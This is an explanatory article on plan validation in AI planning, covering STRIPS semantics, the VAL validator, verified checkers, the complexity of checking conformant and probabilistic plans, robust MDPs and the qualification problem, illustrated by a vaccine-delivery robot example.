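# Plan validation relative to a model and validity in the real world

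## What a plan validator checks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before acting. A planning program, or *planner*, takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Researchers have built planners to move robots around buildings, plan deliveries and help run spacecraft.

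*Plan validation* is the smaller job of checking an existing sequence of actions, whether a planner found it or a person wrote it. A *plan validator* is a program that steps through the sequence and computes what each action would change. It works from a supplied *action model* (most of the planning literature calls this a "domain model"), which describes which actions exist, when each can be done and what each changes. If the situation is uncertain, the validator also needs a supplied set of possibilities to check against.

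A validator checks a plan only against a model, so a plan can pass and still fail when a robot carries it out, because the model was wrong or left something out. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) lists plans that don't work in the real world among the ordinary results of an incorrect model, and safety problems among the extreme ones.

### States, actions and plans

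Classical planning, the simplest form, has no clock time, chance events or hidden information. Bercher and colleagues define it using only sets.

A *fact* is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "robot at store". A *state* is a set of facts: those in the set are true, and every other fact in the model is false. An *action* has *preconditions*, which must hold for it to work, and two kinds of *effect*. Its add effects are facts it makes true and its delete effects are facts it makes false. A precondition can also require a fact to be false. If the preconditions of an action $a$ hold in a state $s$, then doing $a$ leads to the state

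$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

The validator removes the facts on an action's delete list from the state, then adds those on its add list. The order matters only for a fact on both lists, which ends up true.

A planning problem consists of an action model, an *initial state* and a *goal*, which is the set of facts that should hold at the end. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. The validator checks only whether the plan is *valid in the model*, meaning that each action's listed preconditions hold when the action is applied and the final state contains every goal fact. A plan *succeeds in the world* if carrying it out actually achieves the goal.

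The scheme of preconditions, add list and delete list goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS*. They wanted it for a mobile robot, which *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes as able to find its way around several rooms and push objects. Modellers today mostly write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which uses variables. A modeller writes "drive" once, for any truck and any two locations, and software fills in the names. With *m* packages and *n* locations, the single form "package *p* is at location *l*" expands into *m* × *n* facts. Using variables doesn't change the rule for computing the next state.

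### A vaccine delivery

A robot has to take a crate of vaccine from a store to a clinic. The initial state is {robot at store, crate at store, crate cold} and the goal is {crate at clinic, crate cold}. The action model has three actions, and the plan uses each once.

| Step | Needs | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | robot at store, crate at store | crate at store | holding | robot at store, holding, crate cold |
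| Drive | robot at store | robot at store | robot at clinic | robot at clinic, holding, crate cold |
| Unload | robot at clinic, holding | holding | crate at clinic | robot at clinic, crate at clinic, crate cold |

Each action's preconditions are in the state left by the step before, and the last state contains both goal facts. The plan is valid.

If "drive" comes before "load", the validator rejects the plan at the second step, because "load" requires the robot to be at the store and it is already at the clinic. If the plan omits "unload", every remaining action can be done, but "crate at clinic" never becomes true, so the validator rejects the plan at the end.

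"Crate cold" is in every state, although no action mentions it. The computation, which does not involve refrigeration, keeps it in the last state because it was in the first and no delete list removed it.

Now suppose the road out of the store has a locked gate. In the world, "drive" requires the gate to be unlocked, but the model lacks this precondition. The robot loads the crate, reaches the gate and stops. Or suppose the gate is open, but the crate's cooling unit loses power when the robot leaves the store. In the world, "drive" then deletes "crate cold", an effect missing from the model. The robot loads, drives and unloads successfully, but the clinic gets warm vaccine.

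The validator returns "valid" in both cases, and the computation is correct. Its inputs are the action model, the initial state, the goal and the plan, and locking a gate changes none of them. A *false acceptance* is a plan that is valid in the model but does not succeed in the world, and one short plan gives two examples here.

The validation rule can handle the cooling unit, but only if someone first writes the effect into the model. If the delete list of "drive" included "crate cold", the last state would be {robot at clinic, crate at clinic}. That state lacks a goal fact, so the same validator would reject the same plan.

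### What has to be true for the answer to carry over

To conclude that a plan valid in the model will succeed in the world, we must also assume that the model is right about every state and action the plan passes through. This assumption is weaker than assuming a perfect model, but it covers more than most people would think to check.

Vladimir Lifschitz published a theorem on the point for STRIPS in 1987, and the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a version of it that a computer has checked. The theorem uses a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or returns nothing if the action can't be done there. Read that function as the real world. The theorem then needs four things:

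1. The initial description is true. Every listed fact holds, and every unlisted fact is false.
2. Whenever an action's listed preconditions hold, the action can really be done.
3. Its add effects really come true, and its delete effects really become false unless the action also adds them.
4. Every fact that the action doesn't list as an effect stays as it was.

If these conditions hold, a plan whose preconditions are met at each step in the model will run to the end in the world, and the computed final state will correctly describe the real one. If the computed state contains the goal, the goal has been achieved in the world. The locked gate violates condition 2, and the cooling unit violates condition 4.

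The conditions apply only to a set of actions that includes the plan's own, so a badly wrong description of "recharge" does not affect a delivery plan that never recharges. As worded, the theorem requires each action description to be right in every state where the preconditions hold, but its proof goes through the plan one step at a time and uses the description only at the state just reached. The description of "drive" can therefore be wrong about what happens when the robot is empty-handed, because in this plan the robot drives with a crate.

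A plan can also succeed when the model is wrong. If "drive" has an unlisted effect on a fact that no later action needs and the goal doesn't mention, the vaccine still arrives cold. Two errors might also cancel out. But the validator's answer alone doesn't justify relying on this, because it would have been the same if the error had affected a fact that mattered.

### Where the premise hides

The validator's output doesn't include any of the four conditions. Conditions 2 and 4 make up the *completeness assumption*, that an action has no preconditions or effects besides those listed. Modellers don't write this assumption into the model; the validator simply treats the listed preconditions and effects as complete. For example, if a modeller writes that "drive" requires the robot to be at the store, the validator treats that as the only requirement, although the modeller has stated only that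 it is one.

Nilsson and Fikes had a practical reason for reading effects this way. An earlier system by Cordell Green expressed what actions do as logical axioms, and it needed further axioms for what they leave unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After every move, the program might have to prove again that a certain box hadn't shifted. The difficulty of handling everything that an action doesn't change is called the *frame problem*. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it by naming only the relations that an action affects and assuming that the others still hold, which can cut the search drastically. This is a very good bookkeeping device, but it also means that a modeller who leaves a relation out of any action's effects is making a factual claim that the action doesn't change it.

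They did leave room for doubt. A STRIPS delete list may include statements that merely can't be guaranteed any longer after the action, so a modeller who was unsure about the cooling unit could have put "crate cold" on the list for "drive". This helps with doubts that somebody has actually had. (Why conditions and effects go missing in the first place is a larger matter than carelessness.)

Condition 1 contains the *closed-world assumption* that any fact the state doesn't list is false. As a result, the validator's verdict can depend on how the modeller words a fact. Suppose someone remembers the gate and adds it to the model, but nobody has checked whether it is locked, so the initial state lists it as neither locked nor unlocked. If "drive" requires "gate unlocked" to be true, the validator treats the missing fact as false and rejects the plan. If "drive" requires "gate locked" to be false,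 the validator again treats the missing fact as false, but accepts the plan.

Nilsson and Fikes also asked their readers to distinguish an operator from its associated routine. The routine makes the robot move. The operator changes a description during planning, and a validator applies operators, not routines.

### VAL

Checking long plans by hand is impractical. Entrants to the third International Planning Competition, in 2002, produced over 5,000 plans, and Howey and Long (2003) write in *Validating plans with continuous effects* that an automatic validator was essential just to judge the results. The competition used VAL, which competitors also used to debug their planners. Drew McDermott had earlier written a simple validator for PDDL, but it accepted only actions in strict sequence, and the 2002 version of the language had actions that take time and can overlap.

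*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) defines a valid plan as one that is executable and whose final state satisfies the goal. This is the definition above with time added. An action with a duration has conditions and effects at its start and end, plus conditions that must hold throughout. The paper argues that a shared tool is useful because it gives everyone the same reading of the language. Some planners came with proofs of soundness, which show that they output only correct plans, but each proof was relative to its authors' own reading.

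VAL can also explain why it rejected a plan. In an example from Howey and colleagues, a factory machine has a complicated precondition for starting, and the plan fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL identifies the false part of the precondition and reports what has to change. Because it works from the listed preconditions, it can advise switching the machine on only if a modeller recorded that the machine must be on.

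How much the verdict owes to the description shows up nicely in a problem that Howey and Long use to argue for modelling continuous change. A generator must run for 100 time units, burning one unit of fuel in each. Its own tank is full at 60 units, and two spare tanks hold 25 each. Fuel flows out of a spare tank fast at first and then more slowly. Start emptying the first spare tank 5 time units into the run and the fuel level, *t* time units later, is

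$$-0.04t^2 + t + 55$$

which goes above 60 between about *t* = 6.9 and *t* = 18.1. The generator overflows, so the plan is invalid. The earliest safe moment is 6.25 time units in. Many models of the period replaced gradual change with a single jump, and if the modeller books all the generator's fuel consumption at the start of the run, the overflow check passes even for a spare tank emptied in straight away. The fuel would still go all over the floor.

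### Validators with proofs

The usual argument for trusting a validator is that it should be a much simpler program than a planner, so it is easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) give this argument in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, but they also point out that VAL is no longer all that simple, since it implements a complicated semantics in C++.

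In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich found that the plan validator VAL could treat two different facts as the same. Given objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, it would treat a precondition about the pair OA, OB as satisfied by a fact about the pair O, AOB, since both pairs spell OAOB when the names are joined. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried. They reported the bugs and argued for proof over testing, because the confusion of names had never shown up on those problems.

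One validator has been proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small core program has to approve every inference. Its definition of a valid plan takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. The proof shows that a separate, efficient checker reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by that definition. The checker runs at speeds comparable to VAL's. Abdulaziz and Koller built and verified a similar checker for plans with timed actions. It agreed with VAL on every test case and was slower, but never needed more than a second.

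Users still have to trust each validator's parser, which turns the text of a PDDL file into the objects that the proof is about, because the parser itself has not been proved correct. They also have to agree that those 50 lines capture what "valid plan" ought to mean. Abdulaziz and Lammich try to make this easier by proving sanity checks about their definitions, including Lifschitz's theorem.

The Archive of Formal Proofs version also proves that the actions in any well-formed PDDL plan meet all of Lifschitz's conditions. In that theorem, the function that represents the world is built from the action descriptions themselves, so it applies the listed effects whenever the listed preconditions hold. This is a good test of whether the definitions fit together, but the vaccine delivery passes it even when the gate is locked. The proofs rule out false acceptances caused by a mix-up of names like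 VAL's, but not those caused by the locked gate.

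## How the cost of checking depends on the supplied model

Checking a classical plan takes little computation, because the validator goes through the plan only once. Uncertainty can make checking much harder, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how much harder by comparing the running time with the length of the input. The input consists of the action model, the plan, the goal, and either one initial state or an *uncertainty set*, the supplied set of possibilities to check against. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) defines the size of a planning problem as the number of bits used to encode it.

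A fact missing from the model isn't part of the checker's input, so it can't affect how long the check takes or its result. If the model omits the gate outside the vaccine store, checking the delivery plan takes the same time and gives the same result whether the gate is open or locked.

### Which features make checking hard

A problem takes *polynomial time* if some program always solves it in a number of steps within a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square. A yes-or-no question is in *coNP* if every "no" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. It is in *PP* if some program has many possible runs, each taking polynomial time, and more than half of them accept exactly when the answer is "yes".

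*coNP-complete* problems are the hardest in coNP, and a *PP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in PP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. As *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) sets out, PP contains coNP, which contains every yes-or-no question that can be answered in polynomial time.

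A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that must reach the goal from every initial state in the uncertainty set, without any sensing. A *conditional effect* happens only if a further condition holds when the robot carries out the action.

| What the validator must establish | Cost of checking |
|---|---|
| A classical plan reaches the goal | Polynomial |
| A conformant plan reaches the goal, and no effect is conditional | Polynomial |
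| A conformant plan reaches the goal, and some effects are conditional | coNP-complete |
| A plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability | PP-hard |

*Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* (Brafman and Hoffmann, 2003) explains why the conformant case is easy when actions have no conditional effects. Every action must be possible in every case, so its preconditions have to be certain beforehand, and its effects are then certain afterwards. A validator can therefore keep a single set of certain facts, much as it keeps a single set of facts for a classical plan, provided the description of the initial states says which facts are certain. Brafman and Hoffmann tried this idea with FF, a classical planner, which solved a standard puzzle about bombs and toilets in time that grew roughly in proportion to the number of each.

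This method fails when actions have conditional effects. Suppose a robot is either on the left or on the right, and nobody knows which. The action "move right" takes it from left to right and does nothing if it is already on the right. Afterwards the robot is certainly on the right, but a validator that tracks only the facts that are certain can't work this out, because neither location was certain before. The validator would have to check both cases. When effects depend on combinations of many unknown facts, there may be a huge number of cases. Brafman and Hoffmann (2004), in a second paper with the same main title, prove that deciding whether even one fact is certain after a sequence of actions is coNP-complete. The problem is already coNP-complete for a plan with a single action.

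Neither conditional effects nor missing information makes checking hard by itself. If the initial state is known, a validator can look up whether each condition holds. The difficulty comes from combining the two, and the missing information needn't be about the initial state. In *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, Nebel and Backstrom study plans that leave the order of some steps open. Checking these plans takes polynomial time if no effect is conditional and is coNP-complete in general. In their example, recharging a robot fills an almost empty battery but damages a full one, so the effect of "charge" depends on what happened earlier.

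In hierarchical planning, a plan must also be a permitted way of breaking down a larger task. Lin and colleagues report that checking such a plan is hard even with a single, known initial state.

These are all worst cases. To check a conformant plan, Brafman and Hoffmann translate the question into a logical formula and run a SAT solver on it, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. This worked well on their benchmarks because the actions' effects did not interact in very complicated ways.

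### Checking a probability

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, describe BURIDAN, a planner that accepts a plan if its probability of success reaches a threshold set by the user. In their example, a robot has to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper grasps the block 95% of the time and a wet one 50% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds with probability

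$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.815$$

That is below a threshold of 0.9. Drying the gripper first, which works 80% of the time, raises the probability of a dry gripper to 0.94 and the probability of success to 0.923, so this plan passes.

A plan that tries the pickup twice also passes. Under the same model, the second attempt succeeds often enough after a first failure to raise the probability of success to 0.923 as well. But Kushmerick and colleagues note that their model can't represent a robot dropping a block it already holds when it tries another pickup. If the second attempt knocks a held block loose one time in twenty, the real probability of success is about 0.88, which is below the threshold. Leaving out this possibility shortens the calculation slightly but makes the computed probability too high.

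With only a few possible states, as here, the sums are easy. In some problems, though, the number of states that might occur grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions against a threshold is PP-complete when the model describes states by means of facts. (PP is closely related to the counting class #P, which matters again when the action model itself is incomplete.)

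A model can also be "flat", meaning that it lists every state separately and gives each action a table of probabilities from every state to every other. With such a model, a validator can update the probability of each state after each action in time polynomial in the size of the tables. But 20 true-or-false facts give about a million states, and so about a trillion entries in each table. Validation is in a lower complexity class for flat models only because the input is so much larger.

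### Three models of the vaccine delivery

The same effect occurs in the vaccine delivery. Suppose the gate is in fact locked, the crate's cooling unit switches to a battery when the robot leaves the store, and the battery is flat. The plan is still to load, drive and unload.

The bare model includes neither the gate nor the battery. In the gate model, "drive" requires the gate to be unlocked, and nobody knows whether it is. The third model adds the battery, whose charge is also unknown, and gives "drive" a conditional effect that deletes "crate cold" if the battery is flat. With *k* independent unknown facts, there are 2 to the power *k* possible initial states.

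| Model | Unknown facts (*k*) | Initial states | States from which the plan works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0 | 1 | 1 | Valid |
| Gate | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not valid |
| Gate and battery | 2 | 4 | 1 | Not valid |

The bare model needs only the classical check because a conformant problem with nothing unknown is equivalent to a classical one, as *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) points out. For the gate model, the validator only has to track the facts that are certain. "Gate unlocked" isn't one of them, so the validator rejects the plan when it reaches "drive". The third model combines unknown facts with a conditional effect, which makes checking hard in general, although four cases are easy to check.

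The extra detail also changes which repairs the validator accepts. Suppose the robot has a key and an action "open gate", which leaves the gate unlocked whether or not it was locked before. If the robot opens the gate before driving, the plan is valid in the gate model, but in the third model it works from only two of the four initial states, so the validator still rejects it. If the robot also changes the battery before it leaves, the plan works from all four.

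The check that takes the least computing time gives the most favourable verdict because its model lists the fewest ways for the plan to fail. That verdict is wrong in this world, but it would be right on a day with an open gate and a charged battery. On such a day, checks against the two richer models would reject a plan that was going to succeed. Checking against a richer model therefore takes more computing time and can also reject plans that would work.

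A model that leaves something out can reject a plan that a fuller model would accept. Adding an initial state or a precondition to a model can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, whereas adding an effect can change the verdict in either direction. If the store's staff unlock the gate whenever a robot loads a crate, listing "gate unlocked" as an effect of "load" makes the original plan valid in the gate model.

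The number of cases doubles with each unknown fact. At a millionth of a second per case, checking every combination takes about a second for 20 unknown facts, nearly 13 days for 40, and over 36,000 years for 60. A SAT solver is often much faster, but no known method is guaranteed to be. A modeller who needs an answer quickly therefore has a reason to declare some facts known or leave them out, and someone told only that the plan is "valid" can't tell whether this happened.

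### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Researchers have also restricted uncertainty sets openly in order to make calculations feasible. A well-studied case involves *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), models in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities and earns rewards. Instead of a fixed plan there is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions according to the current state. The probabilities usually come from limited data, so in a *robust* MDP the modeller supplies a set of possible probabilities and judges a policy by the worst result anywhere in the set. If $R(\pi, P)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under probabilities $P$, with later rewards counting for less, the task is to find

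$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set. This is the counterpart of checking a plan.

If the set contains only one possibility, the calculation only requires solving linear equations. For general sets it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, proves this with an example that has only one action, so all the difficulty lies in finding the worst case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in an article also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that choosing a policy is also hard for general sets. This result covers even convex sets, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, although convexity makes many other optimisation problems manageable.

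Efficient methods already existed for a narrower class of uncertainty sets. In *Robust dynamic programming* (a 2002 report, published as a journal article in 2005), Iyengar proved that the main results of dynamic programming still hold if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*. Dynamic programming works out each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In 2005, El Ghaoui and Nilim also solved the robust problem with a variant of dynamic programming. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann list both works among those that assume rectangularity, and call the assumption crucial for keeping many of the convenient features of ordinary MDPs.

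A set is rectangular if the possible errors in different states are independent. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_s$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the possible probabilities for what happens next in state $s$. Any member of one state's set can occur together with any member of another's, so a program can look for the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément offers a quick test for a model drawn as a diagram, which is that no uncertain parameter may affect what happens next in two different states, and no constraint may link them.

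In practice this excludes common causes, such as weather that affects every road on a route or a worn motor that affects every movement a robot makes. Suppose the vaccine robot drives to the clinic and then waits an hour in the yard. In frost, the drive succeeds with probability 0.7 and the crate is sure to stay cold. In a heatwave, the drive is sure to succeed and the crate stays cold with probability 0.7. Nobody knows which weather is coming, but the plan succeeds with probability 0.7 either way.

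A rectangular set has to allow frost on the road together with a heatwave in the yard, which gives a worst case of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the clinic requires at least 0.6, the robust check rejects a plan that meets the requirement in either kind of weather.

This mistake is at least a cautious one, because making a set rectangular adds the missing combinations without removing any. Any guarantee that holds over the larger set therefore also holds over the original one. The modeller loses some good plans so that the calculation can finish.

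The trade-off is difficult to avoid while keeping dynamic programming. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only rectangular uncertainty sets work with it. A non-rectangular set may also be compatible, but it then gives essentially the same assessment of a policy as a rectangular one.

### Enlarging the uncertainty set

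An obvious response to a doubtful model is to make the uncertainty set bigger. For badly estimated numbers this works well. Grand-Clément describes sets that contain every probability within some margin of the estimate, with a wider margin where there are fewer observations. He also gives the guarantee that comes with a set built from random data. If $P^0$ stands for the true probabilities, and $z^*$ is the worst-case reward that the best policy $\pi$ promises over the set, then

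$$\Pr\big(R(\pi, P^0) \ge z^*\big) \ge \Pr\big(P^0 \in \mathcal{P}\big)$$

The policy's guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the true model. A larger set contains the true model more often, but it also contains worse cases, so the guarantee is weaker.

If the model allows for too many possibilities, the check can no longer separate good plans from bad ones, because they all get the same result. Suppose the vaccine problem gains one initial state in which the crate is already warm. No plan of any length can then pass, because none of the bare model's actions makes a crate cold. Allowing for the possibility that the robot's motor is dead has the same effect. In a robust MDP, an uncertainty set that contains all possible transition probabilities includes some under which the robot never leaves the store whatever it does, so the worst-case probability of delivery is zero for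 every policy.

A modeller could instead reserve some probability for unforeseen trouble. With a 5% chance that something unspecified ruins the pickup, both plans that scored 0.923 drop to about 0.877. This may be a useful reminder that the model is incomplete, but it lowers both scores equally, even though only the plan with two attempts can knock a held block loose. To distinguish the plans, the modeller would have to specify which action causes the trouble and when.

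More seriously, nobody can include a possibility that the model cannot express. The bare model uses six facts (robot at store, robot at clinic, crate at store, crate at clinic, holding, crate cold). These allow 64 combinations, including impossible ones in which the robot is in two places at once, but none includes a locked gate. A validator that checked plans against all 64 would reject every plan without testing any of them with the gate locked. The same limit applies to robust MDPs, because every member of an uncertainty set assigns probabilities only to states that the modeller has listed.

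Better ways of representing uncertainty help with part of this problem. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* presents PSIPLAN, which handles an incomplete initial description without enumerating all the possible worlds and doesn't need a complete list of objects. A planner of this kind could allow for crates that nobody has counted, but someone still has to decide to include gates in the model.

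### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a book about decisions under uncertainty. He thought that, in principle, a person should consider every possible state of the world in full detail and choose one policy for the rest of their life. He called the proverb "look before you leap" ridiculous if taken that far. People instead make decisions in what he called *small worlds*, which ignore most of the distinctions in the full, or *grand*, world.

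In one of Savage's examples, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. They can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The small world has two states, in which the egg is good or rotten. Each state stands for a set of grand-world states, since the egg might be good while the stove works or while it doesn't.

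The states in an action model are also sets of this kind. "Robot at store, holding, crate cold" includes mornings when the gate is open and mornings when it is locked. The bare model gives "drive" a single result in that state, but in the grand world the robot reaches the clinic on some of those mornings and stops at the gate on others. Adding more initial states to the uncertainty set means checking more of these sets, but it doesn't distinguish between the mornings within each set. Doing that requires a new fact, such as "gate unlocked".

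Savage saw a similar problem with outcomes. The value of an outcome treated as final in a small world depends on further uncertain events in the grand world. The vaccine plan ends with a cold crate at the clinic, but patients benefit only if the clinic has a working fridge, which the goal doesn't mention.

He proposed testing whether a small world is good enough by checking that its probabilities agree with those of the grand world. He thought it unlikely that people would often be misled on this point, but he could not find a practical way to apply the test, which he regarded as a reason for caution. He also had no general rule for choosing a small world, and believed the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

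## Missing preconditions: the qualification problem

Once a modeller has thought of the gate, they can fix the vaccine model with one line that makes "gate unlocked" a precondition of "drive". But the robot also needs inflated tyres and a road that hasn't flooded, and a modeller who adds both of these will still have left out other preconditions, such as the road being clear of fallen trees.

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1977) used a boat to argue that such lists have no natural end. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program needs some general knowledge to solve it, roughly that if people get into a boat on one bank, propel it to the other bank and get out, they are then on the other bank. This isn't strictly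 true, because the boat may leak or have no oars. If someone adds exceptions for leaks and oars, a critic can demand another for a hawk that drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, or for some event "that no-one has previously thought of". McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* listed the rowboat's preconditions in more detail. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another. The best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit this example to McCarthy too, and list it with more ordinary conditions such as fuel in the tank and a connected battery.

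### Three difficulties

The full list of preconditions is too long to write down or to check before acting. Inspecting a car's wiring, battery and tailpipe before every trip would make driving impractical, and Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, points out that the tailpipe could still become clogged while the driver walks round to the door. The list also contains preconditions that nobody has thought of.

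More patient modellers and faster computers help with writing and checking conditions, but they help much less with conditions nobody has thought of. Some of these conditions involve facts that are already in the model. For example, the bare vaccine model includes the fact "holding", and "load" might fail if the robot is already holding a crate. A modeller could find that omission by checking whether each of the six facts matters to "load". Nobody could find the locked gate this way, because none of the six facts is about a gate.

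Ginsberg and Smith list this last case, in which the language can't express the condition, as a separate difficulty, then set it aside and work only on writing conditions down and checking them. That's a sensible way to make progress, but it doesn't cover the case in which the vaccine robot stops at the gate.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy responded by putting an escape clause in the rule, so that people can use a boat to cross a river *unless something prevents it*. The rule remains true even if the boat has no oars. A reasoner then assumes that nothing prevents the crossing unless the known facts imply that something does. McCarthy admitted that, read literally, the rule seems to mean only that a tool works unless it doesn't, but he thought it was still useful because it suggests making a plan that uses the tool.

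He called his method for making the assumption *circumscription*. Take a property $P$, such as "prevents the crossing", and let $A(P)$ stand for everything the model contains about it. Circumscribing $P$ adds the following assumption for every condition $\Phi$ that the language can express:

$$\big[A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

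In words, if $\Phi$ meets all the requirements that the model places on $P$, and applies only to things that have $P$, then $P$ applies to nothing beyond $\Phi$. This means as few things as possible have the property $P$.

In McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the property to minimise is abnormality. For the car, let "ab" mean that something abnormal prevents a normal start. The rule is then

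$$\text{engine off} \wedge \neg\text{ab} \rightarrow \text{engine runs after the key turns}$$

If we add that the engine is off and that a potato in the tailpipe is abnormal (potato → ab), five combinations are consistent with all this.

| Potato in tailpipe | Something abnormal | Engine runs after the key turns |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
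| Yes | Yes | No |

If circumscription minimises "ab" and lets the other facts vary, only the first row remains. A program using it infers that the engine will start and that the tailpipe contains no potato, although nobody has checked.

Now a neighbour reports a potato. Only the last two rows fit the report. Both are equally abnormal, and the engine runs in only one of them. The program therefore withdraws its conclusion that the car will start, but it doesn't conclude that the car won't start, because the rule covers only normal cases. To get that conclusion, the modeller would have to write that the engine starts *if and only if* nothing is abnormal.

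Ordinary logic doesn't support default reasoning because it is *monotonic*, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Default reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, since a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

McCarthy imagined giving the river puzzle to an annoying solver who proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody has said there isn't one. When told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. Puzzles have a convention that rules out such possibilities, and circumscription expresses that convention. But McCarthy acknowledged that someone who met the puzzle's six people on a real river bank would treat the result of circumscription only as a hypothesis, because its correctness depends on whether the reasoner took all the relevant facts into account.

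Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested giving bridges and sea monsters small probabilities instead. He replied that people settle on the normal reading before such things occur to them, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A modeller who tries to enlarge an uncertainty set has the same problem.

### The potato and its cause

Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* credits Lifschitz with discovering in 1987 that minimising abnormality has a serious flaw. In Thielscher's 1996 example, someone puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Nothing suggests that the first action will go wrong, so we expect it to succeed and the second to fail.

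That outcome contains one abnormality, the blocked start. But an outcome in which the potato was somehow too heavy to lift also contains only one. In that case the potato never reached the tailpipe, so the car starts normally.

| | Expected outcome | Anomalous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the potato | Succeeds | Fails |
| Starting the engine | Fails | Succeeds |
| Action abnormally blocked | Starting | Inserting |
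| Abnormal before either action | Nothing | Potato too heavy, inserting blocked |

Circumscription discards an outcome only if another has a strictly smaller set of abnormalities. Here one action is blocked in each outcome, but not the same one, so circumscription keeps both. The program can't predict that the potato will go in, or that the car won't start. In Thielscher's later example, a robot can glue a block to a table or move it onto another block. No action is possible in every minimal outcome, so the robot can't rely on any plan.

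The expected outcome has an explanation that the anomalous one lacks. Putting a potato in the tailpipe causes the engine not to start, but nothing causes the potato to be heavy. Thielscher builds this distinction into the theory by treating "starting is blocked" as an ordinary fact that actions can change. It is false by default at the beginning and then keeps its value until something changes it.

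In the example, inserting the potato makes "potato in tailpipe" true. This causes "tailpipe clogged", which causes "starting is blocked". The theory compares outcomes only by what is abnormal *before the first action*, as in the last row of the table. The expected outcome has no initial abnormalities and the anomalous one has two, so the program keeps the expected outcome and correctly predicts that the engine won't start.

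The same theory also handles inconclusive evidence. Thielscher describes a neighbourhood where someone puts potatoes in tailpipes. After a car has stood there for a while, it may have a potato in its tailpipe, so the theory no longer supports the conclusion that the engine will start. An earlier method by Yoav Shoham, which minimises abnormalities at earlier times first, gives the right answer in the two-action example. But it assumes there are no abnormalities except those that can be proved, so it would still predict that the engine will start.

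A program can also use the theory to find possible reasons an action failed. Suppose the known causes of a failed start are a clogged tailpipe, an empty tank, a low battery and an engine fault. If the tailpipe is clear and there is fuel, the program infers that the battery is low or the engine is faulty.

Sometimes no listed cause explains a failure. The engine fails to start, the driver waits, and then it starts, although waiting changes none of the facts in the model. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous", and in the theory it applies to that particular attempt and has no stated reason. He regards it as a sign that the agent knows only part of what matters. The driver now knows that the list of causes is incomplete, but not what to add to it.

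Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, give a variant in a logic with explicit time. Actions can take time, so a potato can arrive after the driver has begun to start the car. The modeller must also decide whether attempting a blocked action has no effect, a known effect, or unknown effects that keep spreading after the attempt ends. They observe that most research in any formalism assumes explicit information about at least some of the obstacles is already available.

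### Deriving obstacles from general constraints

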